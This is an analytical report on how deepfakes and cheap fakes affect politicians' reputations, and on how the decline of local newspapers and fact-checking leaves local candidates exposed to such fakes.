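Only the deepfake significantly lowered the politician's integrity rating compared with the genuine clip. But it did not do significantly more damage than the cheap fake, which was at least as good at making people believe the lie.

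In the three experiments, ratings fell by 4.5% of the scale for Warren, about 5% for the Dutch politician and about 9% for von der Leyen. The average presidential advertisement in the experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck moved favourability by little more than 1% of the scale. The fakes had larger effects, but they showed a scandal or an offensive remark, which most advertisements don't. Von der Leyen's loss may be slightly exaggerated, because her genuine clip about Christian values could have improved some people's opinion of her.

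Not all deepfakes do measurable harm to the politician they show. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish study by Gillian Murphy and colleagues, in which an undergraduate with no special training made the most convincing deepfakes he could, and 443 people saw fake stories about two politicians. An audio version of a story about Simon Harris, now the deputy prime minister, made people 31% less willing to vote for him, and a video version made with a paid service made them 23% less willing. The fakes of Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, had no effect on voting intentions. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) also did not find that deepfakes of Joe Biden lowered people's opinion of him.

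### Harm from fakes that viewers doubt

The longest of these experiments followed more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people for about a week in 2021. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues published the results in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants.

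In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) found that both fakes lowered viewers' opinions of the politicians they showed, even though the fakes were wildly out of character and viewers found them much less believable than genuine speeches. Viewers' opinions on the issues didn't change. For example, Americans who watched the fake of Pelosi did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

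That headline may go too far, because an average can fall even if nobody who recognises the fake changes their mind. Suppose three-quarters of viewers dismiss a clip completely, while the rest believe it and lower their rating by two points. The average rating drops by half a point, even though the average viewer finds the clip hard to believe. Comparing believers with doubters wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people who already like a politician have more reason to doubt the clip.

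Still, an earlier experiment suggests that damage doesn't simply increase with belief. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) showed 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. Viewers found the plausible version much more credible, but the implausible ones did more damage. A forger therefore has to choose between a mild remark that more people will believe and an outrageous one that can hurt the politician more among those who believe it.

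In the 2026 study, the damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician beforehand. Opponents' opinion was already so low that it could hardly fall further. Dobber and colleagues, by contrast, found that the crucifixion joke mostly didn't bother the party's voters. Damage among supporters probably loses a politician more votes in a primary or a nonpartisan race, where supporters can switch candidates without knowingly crossing party lines.

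The damage to Pelosi had largely faded by the end of the week, and the effects of ordinary advertisements fade quickly too. We can't infer from this how long a fake of an unknown candidate would matter, because Pelosi had a long-established reputation that opinions could return to. Voters might forget a clip of an unknown candidate just as quickly, or it might remain the only thing they know about that person.

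Seeing a deepfake more than once may increase the damage. In the 2026 study, Americans who saw the fake twice thought even less of Pelosi, although they didn't find it more believable. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* reports that repetition does increase belief, especially among people who get their news mainly from social media.

### Deepfakes compared with text and cheap fakes

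Most experiments suggest that a written lie or a crude edit can do about as much damage as a deepfake. In the Irish study, deepfakes were not consistently better than text at turning people against a politician, but they were better at creating false memories. About 6% of people who read a fake story falsely remembered the event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for the version made with a paid service.

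*Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) found that audiovisual fakes were no more believable than the same disinformation in another form. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) tested text, AI-generated pictures and genuine videos in a false context on 982 Americans, using two news topics. The only visuals with a clear advantage were the videos, which required no AI, and only when the topic was Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

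*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), an experiment with 2,085 people, is an important exception. Fake videos about a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for him or her. Cheap fakes and deepfakes both had these effects, but text alone did not.

The politician in Dan's experiment was fictitious, according to Weikmann and colleagues, whereas Warren and the Irish politicians were real and famous. Perhaps a written accusation is enough to damage a politician people can already picture, but an accusation against an unknown one needs pictures. If so, being able to make a video cheaply would matter more in a local race than in a national one. But one experiment with an invented politician is weak evidence for this, and even there the forger didn't need AI.

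### Warnings and fact-checks

Dan also found that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it. In the 2026 study of Pelosi and Buma, fact-checks made people believe the fakes even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. General advice on spotting false news, which some participants read before watching, had almost no effect.

Several things could explain the disagreement. Most viewers already doubted the fakes of Pelosi and Buma, so a fact-check had little false belief left to correct. A sex or corruption scandal is also a factual accusation, so people may know exactly what to disregard once a journalist has disproved it. The politicians' fame could also explain the difference. If a fake is nearly all that people know about a politician, disproving it removes nearly all their reason to dislike that politician. This would help obscure candidates,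 provided that somebody publishes a fact-check and voters see it.

Warnings about deepfakes can also damage trust in genuine videos. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) showed 1,396 Americans a video of a fictional politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw an actor's real performance and others saw a deepfake version, with or without a general warning that such fakes exist.

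On a seven-point scale, the warning increased suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and suspicion of the genuine video by 0.73. So it made people more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart. A second experiment, with 1,925 people, used a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect abortion rights. The warning increased suspicion of that clip by only 0.26 points.

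Warnings may therefore harm genuine videos of unknown politicians more than those of famous ones. Ternovski and colleagues did not design the two experiments to test this, and the videos differed in more than the politician's fame, since recommending essential oils for cancer is stranger than being a moderate Republican in a debate. But a council candidate whose only publicity is a home-made video has more to lose from general suspicion than a senator does.

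Barari and colleagues also tried teaching people about deepfakes and reminding them to think about accuracy. These measures reduced the fakes' effects only sometimes, and only slightly.

### A ballot measure that nobody had heard of

An experiment at Utah Valley University avoided the effect of a politician's fame by using a fictional ballot measure. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) asked 632 Americans how they would vote on the measure, a housing assistance initiative. They divided participants into supporters, opponents and undecided voters, then randomly assigned people in each group to watch one of four videos. One real and one AI-generated video supported the initiative, and one of each opposed it. Afterwards, participants said again how they would vote.

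Nobody could have had an opinion of this initiative beforehand, although many people surely had views on housing assistance. That makes the situation a bit like a local race in which voters know nothing about the candidates.

The change in opinion did not differ significantly between real and AI-generated videos. Amacher and colleagues concluded that deepfakes influenced voters "just as effectively as real media", and KSL repeated the claim in its headline, *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). The study's evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion, for three reasons.

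The sample was too small to show that the effects were equal. If half of the 632 people saw a real video and half an AI-generated one, the margin of error for a difference in the yes vote is almost 8 percentage points. A comparison of two individual videos, with about 158 viewers each, has a margin of 11 points. Splitting those viewers into supporters, opponents and undecided voters leaves roughly 50 in each group and a margin of about 19 points.

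Comparing people's answers before and after the video can narrow these margins considerably. They would still be large compared with the effect of an average down-ballot advertisement, which was only a point or two in the tests that Hewitt and colleagues analysed. If the real video had moved people by 4 points and the fake by none, the experiment could easily have missed the difference.

To show that two videos are equally effective, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then show that the whole margin of error falls within that limit. With a limit of 3 points and a single vote question, this would take about 4,800 people per video, or 9,500 in all.

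The second problem is that the experiment had no group that watched nothing, so it can't show that either kind of video changed opinions. The two kinds would also appear equally effective if neither had any effect.

The researchers' measure of change makes this worse. They recorded how far each person's answer moved but ignored the direction. Suppose a video has no effect, but when people answer again, one in five happens to move up a point and another one in five moves down a point. The average change is zero, but by this measure it is 0.4 points. If a video supporting the initiative turned someone against it, that would also count as evidence of the video's influence.

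Finally, the videos presented arguments about a policy and did not make a candidate appear to say something shameful. The result is therefore much more relevant to whether campaigns can replace a human presenter with an artificial one than to whether a deepfake can ruin a school board candidate's reputation.

### An experiment with known and unknown politicians

No experiment seems to have tested whether the same fake does more damage to an unknown politician than to a famous one. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* comes closest, because a prominent Democrat is presumably less familiar to Dutch viewers than to Americans. But the two audiences also differ in their party systems, news media and feelings about American politics, so it would be hard to attribute a difference in their reactions to familiarity.

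In *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects*, 1,904 Americans saw a mock social media feed containing images of an invented politician. Sexually explicit fakes lowered ratings of the politician's competence and trustworthiness and made people less willing to vote for him or her. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the fakes hurt male politicians more than female ones. The experiment included no famous politicians, so it does not show whether fame would have reduced the damage.

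A direct test would put the same words, in a fake of the same quality, into the mouths of three kinds of candidate:

- a nationally known politician
- an unknown candidate with a party label
- an unknown candidate without one

Removing the famous politician's party label would achieve little, since most people would know the party anyway. For each kind of candidate, half the participants would see the fake and half would see a neutral clip. Everyone would then choose between that candidate and the same opponent, and answer again a week later.

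A famous politician and an unknown one also differ in age, looks and manner, so researchers should use several of each. Better still, they could create the familiarity themselves. For a month, half the participants would receive regular news stories and speeches about an invented candidate, and the rest would receive nothing. Everyone would then see the same fake of the candidate. A month of news wouldn't make the candidate as familiar as a president, but it would probably be enough to detect whether familiarity helps. Using an invented candidate would also make it easier to justify waiting a week before telling participants that the clip was fake.

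The sample has to be large. To detect a difference of *d* in the share of people who support a candidate, each group needs about this many people:

2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *p* is the candidate's normal support. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If *p* is 50% and *d* is 3 percentage points, the experiment needs about 4,360 people per group.

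That is enough to detect whether a fake hurts one candidate by 3 points. Testing whether it hurts an unknown candidate by 3 points more than a famous one is harder, because researchers must compare two uncertain effects. They need twice as many groups, each twice as big.

| Question | Groups | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fake cost an unknown candidate 3 points? | 2 | 8,700 |
| Does it cost an unknown candidate 3 points more than a famous one? | 4 | 34,900 |
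| Does the damage differ by 3 points between any two of the three kinds of candidate? | 6 | 52,300 |

The researchers would need fewer people if they also asked them how they would vote before showing them the clip. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the researchers need only 36% as many people, or about 19,000 for the full experiment. If a quarter dropped out within a week, they would need to start with about 25,000 to still have that many. The correlation may be weaker for unknown candidates, because people tend to give less stable answers about them.

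An experiment of this size is feasible, since the advertising studies by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck and by Hewitt and colleagues both had more participants.

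## What is lost when a local newspaper closes?

In Dan's experiment with an invented politician, a journalist's fact-check undid much of the damage a fake caused. In a real town, a journalist first has to hear about the fake and then publish a correction that voters will see. If anyone does this for a council race, it is usually someone at the local newspaper. Researchers have measured how the decline of newspapers affects elections, although they weren't studying fakes.

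### How much local news remains

About 5,400 newspapers remain in the United States, 40% fewer than in 2004, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* draws on Northwestern University's annual State of Local News report. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed, nearly three a week. Thirty were in Illinois, where five counties along a 130-mile stretch of the southern part of the state now have essentially no local journalism.

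*Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), from Northwestern's Medill Local News Initiative, defines a news desert as a county without any source of professional, locally based news. It counts 238, about one American county in thirteen and 26 more than a year earlier. It also counts 287 local news startups between 2022 and 2026, but most startups are in metropolitan areas and do little for rural counties without local news.

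*The State of Local News 2025* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2025) reports that about 50 million Americans had limited or no access to local news in 2025. That total includes people in counties with a single outlet (Media Confidential, 2026), so the number living in news deserts, which are mostly rural, is much smaller.

A county can have a newspaper and still have nobody to cover its council races. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for policies to support local journalism, estimates that the country has the equivalent of 7.8 local journalists for every 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002. About 70% of counties, with 209 million people, are below that average.

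The United States has half a million elected offices, or about 150 for every 100,000 people. There are now about 19 offices for each local journalist, up from about four in 2002. Only some of these offices are on the ballot in any one year, but the journalists also have to cover crime, weather and sport.

*The Great Gutting of US Newspapers* (Hayes and Lawless, 2021) reports that by 2021 Americans had access to less coverage of their local governments than at any time in modern history. Newspapers ran a third fewer stories about school boards in 2017 than in 2003. Papers with a circulation under 15,000 cut their coverage of schools by 56% on average, according to Rebuild Local News' *Research on Local News*.

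Television is unlikely to fill the gap. Indianapolis used to have four competitive television newsrooms, but mergers are shrinking them, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026). The political scientist Joshua McCrain found that stations covered more national politics after the broadcasting company Sinclair bought them, according to the Niskanen Center's *Can TV News Keep Politics Local?* (2021).

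### Effects on voters and elections

For *The Decline of Local News and Its Effects*, Hayes and Lawless (2018) searched the largest newspaper in each US House district and collected every story that mentioned a major-party House candidate in the last 30 days of the 2010 and 2014 campaigns, more than 10,000 in all. The typical race got 2.5 fewer stories in 2014 than in 2010. They then compared the change in each district with the answers of 9,500 people who took the same survey in both years.

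They estimate that a fall of about 14 stories made people 3.9 percentage points less likely to place the Democratic candidate to the left of the Republican, 1.7 points less likely to say how they would vote, and only 0.5 points less likely to be able to rate their current representative. An average House race got roughly 14 stories in total in 2010. If the relationship holds that far, losing all of a newspaper's coverage would leave about one more voter in 25 unable to say which candidate was further left.

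Following the same people over time supports a causal reading, because their education and general interest in politics change little in four years. Hayes and Lawless also accounted for changes in candidates' spending. But a race that becomes closer attracts more reporters, more leaflets from outside groups and more conversation, and voters could learn from any of these. Most of the decline in coverage came from races becoming less competitive. Between the two years, safe districts lost an average of only 0.7 stories and competitive districts lost 0.6.

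Newspapers also ran about three times as many stories on competitive House races as on landslides, according to Brookings' *The troubling causes and consequences of diminished local news*. If editors treat local races the same way, a surviving newspaper is most likely to cover the close races, where a fake could change the outcome.

For mayoral races, the main evidence comes from California. *Political Consequences of the Endangered Local Watchdog* (Rubado and Jennings, 2020) compared staffing at 11 newspapers with the results of 246 mayoral elections in 46 cities between 1994 and 2014. After deeper staff cuts, fewer candidates ran, winners had larger margins and more mayors faced no opponent. Turnout may have fallen too, but the evidence for that was weaker.

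It is less clear whether the staff cuts caused these changes. A local recession could drive away a newspaper's advertisers and also discourage people from running for mayor, and 11 newspapers are a small sample for telling the two explanations apart. If the cuts were the cause, they made it harder for a fake to change the result, because a forger has to sway more votes when the margin is larger and can't unseat a mayor who runs unopposed.

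An example from Boise, Idaho, is even weaker evidence that reduced coverage lowers turnout. The share of the Idaho Statesman's news space devoted to the mayor fell from 7.7% in 2001 to 3.5% in 2011, while turnout in the mayoral election fell from 24.8% to 11.4%. Rebuild Local News points out that both figures dropped by 54%, but a dull race would have reduced both coverage and turnout.

*Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (Darr, Hitt and Dunaway, 2018) provides the best evidence that closures themselves change how people vote. The researchers compared communities that had lost a newspaper with similar ones that hadn't, measuring how often voters chose one party for president and another for the Senate. This split-ticket voting was about 1.9% lower in counties with a closure, they wrote in Scientific American.

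They also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. They examined 2012 votes in counties whose newspapers closed in 2013 or 2014, when those papers were still publishing. These counties did not differ from their matches, which makes it less likely that newspapers tend to close in places where people already vote by party.

Darr and colleagues found no sign that people knew less about politics after a newspaper closed, so they think people relied more on party labels. Daniel Moskowitz's research on television fits this explanation. According to the Niskanen Center, local television news helps people learn about their governors and senators and encourages them to split their tickets.

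The researchers note that three US House races in 2018 had margins smaller than the 1.9% drop in split-ticket voting they found. But that drop doesn't give one party an equal gain, because some voters return to the Democrats and others to the Republicans.

More recently, Jianing Li of Rutgers University and Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that people who lose their local newspaper also consume less mainstream national news and more partisan news, according to Issaquah Reporter's *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed* (2026). People who turned to partisan sources were more likely to believe lies from their own party's elites. These people may already have been more inclined to believe such lies, however, and national politicians seldom comment on candidates for county commission.

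### Noticing a fake, tracing it and telling voters

When a fake appears, a local reporter can notice it, find out who made it and tell voters. Research on newspaper decline covers some of these jobs much more than others.

Reporters are often not the first to notice a fake. Paul Vallas's own campaign denounced the fake recording in Chicago, and one of Julia Brim-Edwards's donors complained to the state about the altered picture of her. After the California study, *Newspaper Decline and the Effect on Local Government Coverage* (Jennings, 2019) reported on interviews with journalists at the newspapers involved. One theme was that their papers had moved from setting the agenda to reacting to events. A newspaper that mostly reacts can still investigate a fake if someone reports it.

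People in news deserts may not know whom to tell about a fake. In a Medill survey, 9% of them had spoken with a journalist in the past five years, compared with 22% of people in places with plenty of news, according to Media Confidential. The survey compared different places, so the gap may have causes other than closures. Neither the interviews nor the survey can show how many fakes go unnoticed.

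Finding out who made a fake takes more time and skill. OPB's reporters had to examine metadata just to show that the Brim-Edwards picture was AI-made, and the Oregon Journalism Project got its investigation of a video wrong.

Nobody seems to have measured how often local reporters identify who made a fake, how many hours it takes them, or how much less of this work they do after staff cuts. This may also be the hardest part of their job for anyone else to take over. A candidate can deny a clip within minutes, but a campaign with a handful of staff is unlikely to have anyone who can trace it, and voters have reason to distrust what a campaign says about its opponent.

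The evidence is better on whether voters will be told about a fake. In *The Local News Crisis and Political Scandal*, Hayes examined newspaper coverage of state and congressional scandals from 1990 to 2022 and found that scandals now get about a quarter of the coverage they once did. The decline is directly related to newsroom cuts. Newspapers that give so little room to real scandals probably won't give much to correcting an invented one. But they are also less likely to repeat the accusation, so the forger loses publicity too.

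Even a well-staffed newspaper reaches only some voters. In the Medill survey, 33% of people in places with plenty of news subscribed or donated to a newspaper, compared with 15% in news deserts. Traffic to local newspapers' websites has dropped by 50%, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). Peterson and McCrain, in *Local political news may not be enough to help outlets*, found that mayoral elections did not increase people's use of local news. People who vote in local elections probably read more local news than their neighbours, so a correction may reach more of the electorate than these figures suggest.

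### When party voting limits the damage

A newspaper's closure could also make some fakes less harmful. If people vote more by party after losing their newspaper, fewer of them will abandon a candidate because of a fake video. Whether this makes up for having no newspaper to correct the fake depends largely on whether the ballot shows the candidates' parties.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 voters in a state House race would consider either party's candidate, and that a fake turns all 10 against one of the candidates. Suppose also that the town has a newspaper, that a third of voters see its correction, and that half of those who see it believe it. The newspaper then undoes a sixth of the damage, so the candidate loses 8.3 votes per 100 instead of 10.

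Once the newspaper has closed, nobody corrects the fake, but more people vote by party. If we treat the 1.9% from Darr and colleagues as 1.9 voters in every 100, only 8.1 are still open to persuasion, so the candidate loses 8.1 votes. The missing correction and the increase in party voting almost exactly cancel out. In this example, the closure makes the fake more harmful only if the newspaper would have undone more than 19% of the damage.

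In a nonpartisan council race, perhaps 60 percent of voters can be persuaded. This remains true after the newspaper closes because the ballot has no party labels for them to follow.

| Votes the fake costs the candidate, per 100 voters | Town with a newspaper | Town without one |
|---|---|---|
| State House race with party labels | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Nonpartisan council race | 50 | 60 |

All of these numbers except the 1.9 are invented, and an actual fake would not persuade every open voter. A less persuasive fake would shrink all four figures in proportion, so the comparison between towns would stay the same. The bigger uncertainty is whether a result about presidential and Senate votes applies to a state House race, where most people may follow the party label whether or not they have a newspaper.

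Other research supports the idea that party loyalty limits the damage. Brian Hamel and Michael Miller found that scandals have cost members of Congress less support since 1994. The political science site Good Authority describes their work and suggests partisanship as one explanation.

Primary candidates all share a party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them, just as in a nonpartisan race. This matters in news deserts, since many rural counties vote so heavily for one party that the primary effectively decides who takes office. In a nonpartisan race, losing the newspaper may also take away voters' easiest way to find out which candidate is on their side, so a forged party endorsement could be more persuasive.

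### Imitation newspapers and neighbourhood groups

Some of the websites that appear when newspapers close only look like news. Political activists often set up "pink slime" sites, which imitate traditional news outlets while promoting a partisan agenda, according to The Bulwark's *Phantom Candidates and Ghost Newspapers*. A site like this could present a fake as a news story, and its owners would have no reason to correct it. AI also makes it easy to fill the rest of the site with articles, much as the Philadelphia sheriff's campaign used ChatGPT to write fake news stories.

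Forgers can exploit people's trust in newspapers without creating a whole website. The account that shared the fake Vallas recording posed as a local news outlet, and Rob Imhoff's billboard in Oregon showed a front page from the nonexistent Deschutes Chronicle. Regular readers of the local press in Bend would probably know that no such paper exists, but fewer people could be sure in a county that has lost three newspapers and gained a couple of websites.

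Many people also get local news from Facebook groups and messaging apps, where neighbours discuss road closures, lost dogs and the council. Facebook doesn't show every post to every member, but in a town where 3,000 people vote, a forger's post in a group with 2,000 local members could still reach much of the electorate in an evening, which would normally cost money.

Group members can do some of a reporter's work. Ordinary viewers noticed the flaws in Daniel Wong's video of invented supporters, and readers caught the Oregon Journalism Project's mistake about the flag. A neighbour who was at the meeting shown in a clip can say so in a reply underneath it. People who watched the clip are likely to see that reply but may never see a newspaper's correction.

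But a volunteer who moderates one of these groups and supports one candidate can delete the reply and keep the clip. When somebody forwards the clip to another group in a messaging app, the replies don't go with it. Researchers can't search private groups the way Livernoche and colleagues searched X, so they may never count a fake that circulates only among neighbours.

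## Who checks a false claim about a local candidate?

Professional fact-checkers, social media users and the candidate can correct a fake, even in a town without a newspaper. But fact-checkers rarely cover local politicians, Facebook's volunteer system favours posts that are spreading widely, and many local candidates can't reach enough voters on their own.

### Professional fact-checkers

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University in North Carolina, has counted fact-checking projects since 2014. There were 437 worldwide on June 1, 2026 (Ryan 2026, *2026 census*). The number in the United States fell from 65 to 61 during 2025. The losses included The Washington Post's Fact Checker column, which had run for almost 20 years.

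The lab's detailed count of local projects is older, from the 2022 midterms. *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* (Stencel, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) found 50 projects that focused on a state or city, spread across 25 states and the District of Columbia. The other 25 states had none. In November 2024, Poynter (2024) reported that nearly 30 states had no dedicated local fact-checkers. That figure may come from the lab's initial count for 2022, which was 29 states before the researchers found a few more projects.

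The number may have fallen a little since then. Fewer of the television company Tegna's local stations now take part in its fact-checking project. But Gigafact, a nonprofit that helps local newsrooms publish short yes-or-no fact-checks, grew from three partners in 2022 to more than a dozen by June 2025, according to *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025). Its newer partners include newsrooms in North and South Dakota.

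Stencel and colleagues also looked at whose claims the 50 local projects checked between January 1, 2022 and election day:

| Office | Number of politicians | Checked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 50 | 19 (38%) |
| US senator | 100 | 16 (16%) |
| US representative | 435 | 33 (8%) |
| State legislator | 7,386 | 47 (0.6%) |
| Mayor of a city of at least 30,000 people | More than 1,400 | 7 (0.5%) |

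Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, had 28 claims checked, while all the mayors together had 11. The projects published 976 fact-checks, or about two a month per project, so they had to leave almost all claims unchecked.

These figures cover claims made by politicians. A deepfake is usually a claim about a politician by somebody else, so the chance that a fact-checker will examine a fake of a state legislator isn't necessarily 0.6%. A sensational video might interest a fact-checker who would ignore the same legislator's speeches. Ordinary reporters can expose fakes too. Oregon had no dedicated fact-checking project in November 2022, according to *Fact deserts leave states vulnerable to election lies* (Stencel, Ryan and Bricchi, 2022), but its public broadcaster reported on several of the local cases from 2026.

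### How fact-checkers choose claims

Checking a clip of a council candidate can take as long as checking one of a senator, but far fewer people will want to read the result. According to Poynter (2023), national political fights attract bigger audiences, and editors have to show their funders that many people care about fact-checking. Money is now even tighter. In a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network (2026), three-quarters of fact-checkers called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff the year before. The network also reports that coverage of every topic fell.

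Partnerships with local newsrooms don't necessarily produce fact-checks of local candidates. PolitiFact partnered with newsrooms in nine states for the 2026 midterms, its largest such network so far. Sanders (2026), in *PolitiFact announces national partner network to cover critical midterm races*, says the network's purpose is to rate claims in "high-stakes Senate and gubernatorial races". By late August, PolitiFact's *2026 Midterms* page listed 34 fact-checks.

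The format of a fact-check also affects which claims get checked. Wisconsin Watch, a Gigafact partner, drops claims that it can't turn into a yes-or-no question. "Did this candidate say this?" fits that format well if somebody can establish the answer. The altered picture of Julia Brim-Edwards is harder to turn into such a question because it contained no statement to check.

### What replaced fact-checking on Facebook

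Until 2025, Meta paid American fact-checkers to rate suspicious posts on Facebook and Instagram, and showed posts they rated false to fewer people. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace this programme in the United States with Community Notes, a system X (formerly Twitter) had developed. Volunteers write a short correction, other volunteers rate it, and the platform displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

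X's algorithm models each rating roughly like this:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates these quantities from everyone's past ratings. If only conservatives like a note, its slant explains their ratings and its helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when liberals like the note too, because slant can't explain ratings from both sides. The platform displays notes whose score is high enough.

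X doesn't give a note any status until it has at least five ratings, according to a 2024 copy of Community Notes' documentation, *Contributor scores*. Meta says the number needed varies with who rates the note and how much they usually disagree (Oversight Board, *Community Notes PAO Request*, 2025).

Suppose 3,000 neighbours see a public post about a school board candidate, and someone proposes a Community Note on it. If one in 500 of those neighbours is a Community Notes volunteer and half of the volunteers rate the note, it gets three ratings. Volunteers elsewhere can also rate it through a special feed, but that feed prioritizes notes on recent and viral posts, according to Meta's *Community Notes* rules. A volunteer in another state also has little basis for judging whether the candidate really made the statement in the post.

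X often doesn't display Community Notes even when many people have rated them. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analyses the notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Its totals imply that human-written notes got an average of about 81 ratings each, yet X displayed only 8.9% of them, and 5.7% of those about politics. About four in five still needed more ratings, some because only one side supported them.

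X also lets AI accounts write notes, and these did better, with 18% displayed. AI can write notes on posts that no human volunteer has covered, but people still have to rate the notes, so it doesn't fix the shortage of ratings.

Meta's rules also make it harder to add notes to local posts. Notes can't appear on advertisements, in private messages or on posts with a limited audience, which excludes private neighbourhood groups. According to Meta's *Community Notes* sign-up page, they can't appear on reels either, the short videos that a forger would be likely to post. Every note must link to a source, which is difficult if no newspaper has written about the fake, though a volunteer might find a recording of a council meeting instead.

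The new system has some advantages. Meta's fact-checkers generally couldn't rate posts by politicians, whereas volunteers can write notes on them. Meta also notifies some people who commented on or shared a post before its note appeared. But a note doesn't reduce the number of people who see the post.

Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day with Community Notes as it did under its old fact-checking programme. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* found that the two systems cover very different posts. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US fact-checkers had examined since April 2025 carried a corrective note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. One of the posts without a note made a false claim about voter fraud in the New York mayoral election.

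Nobody seems to have published separate figures for notes about local politics. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of notes but put all politics in one category. It found that volunteers concentrated on a small share of posts. Earlier research it reviews suggests that volunteers prefer posts by influential accounts, while professional fact-checkers are more likely to examine less influential ones. If so, replacing the professionals made it less likely that anyone would correct a post by an obscure account.

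Volunteers may agree more easily on notes about obscure local disputes, such as a nonpartisan argument over closing a school, if enough of them take an interest. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot attracted 90 proposed notes, more than any other post in the four years, but none had enough agreement for X to display it.

Notes also take time to appear, an average of 26 hours for those that X displayed. The wait varies widely. In R Street Institute's more recent data, half of the notes that got a verdict had it within about six hours, but one in ten took nearly two days. Ordinary replies are much faster. In another study that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, 99.3% of misleading posts had a reply debunking them within two hours.

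### A robocall and a school board clip

The Biden robocall shows how quickly people can expose a fake when its target is famous. The calls went out on Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary. They used the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former head of the state Democratic Party who was helping Biden's campaign there, so voters who called back reached someone who immediately understood the problem and knew whom to tell. By the end of Monday, NBC News had reported the call, the White House had confirmed it was fake, and the state's attorney general had opened an investigation.

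Finding out who was responsible took longer. The attorney general named the Texas company behind the calls on February 6. Later that month, the magician who had made the recording told NBC that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him for it. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

The fake call in New Hampshire was corrected quickly even though the state had no local fact-checking project in 2022, so a quick correction may not require one. But national reporters were already in the state for the primary, and the president's staff could deny the call at once. We don't know how many people who heard the call also heard the correction before they voted.

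A deepfake could show a school board candidate promising to close a school she has spent years defending. An anonymous account could post it in a private Facebook group at 10 a.m. on the Saturday before a Tuesday election.

| Time | Who could act | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 10–11 a.m. | Group members can question the clip, and the moderator can delete it | Few members know the candidate's voice, and the moderator may be busy or support her opponent |
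| Saturday, noon | The candidate can post a denial | She may be out knocking on doors, or not belong to the group |
| Saturday afternoon | Friends can report the clip to Facebook and call a reporter | The group is private, so the clip can't get a Community Note, and the weekly paper has already gone to press |
| Sunday | Volunteers can call on voters, and a regional television station could cover the story | The station has a small weekend staff and dozens of other races to cover |
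| Monday, 9 a.m. | The school district can check its meeting recordings, and state officials can take a complaint | The forger may not have said where the candidate was speaking |
| Monday evening | A local news site can publish what it has found | People who saw the clip on Saturday may not read it |
| Tuesday, 7 a.m. | Anyone can still correct the clip | People are voting, and some have already voted early or by post |

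This candidate has a day longer than Biden had, but most of that time falls on a weekend. Her neighbours could act first but can't prove much, while the people with recordings and legal powers may not start until Monday.

The outcome could easily be different depending on what the clip claims to show. If it claims to show Thursday's board meeting, anyone who was there can contradict it within minutes. If it claims to be a secret recording from a private party, even officials reached on Monday may be unable to disprove it before the vote.

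### What the candidate can do

The White House could deny the robocall without buying advertising because a statement from the president's staff is news. A school board candidate may have no press officer or list of reporters to call. She can record a denial on her phone, but voters who don't know her voice can't easily tell which recording is genuine. Replying could also draw attention to a clip that most voters haven't seen, so she may prefer to ignore it, as Adrian Perkins did in Shreveport.

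A small electorate makes replying easier, however. Ten volunteers who each visit 15 homes an hour can reach 1,200 homes in eight hours on Sunday. That is two-thirds of the homes in a town with 3,000 voters in 1,800 homes, but only 2% of those in a county with 100,000 voters in 60,000 homes. At a few cents per text, a campaign could also message everyone in the small town for perhaps $100, but phone companies require campaigns to register before they send bulk texts. A candidate who starts the paperwork on Saturday is probably too late.

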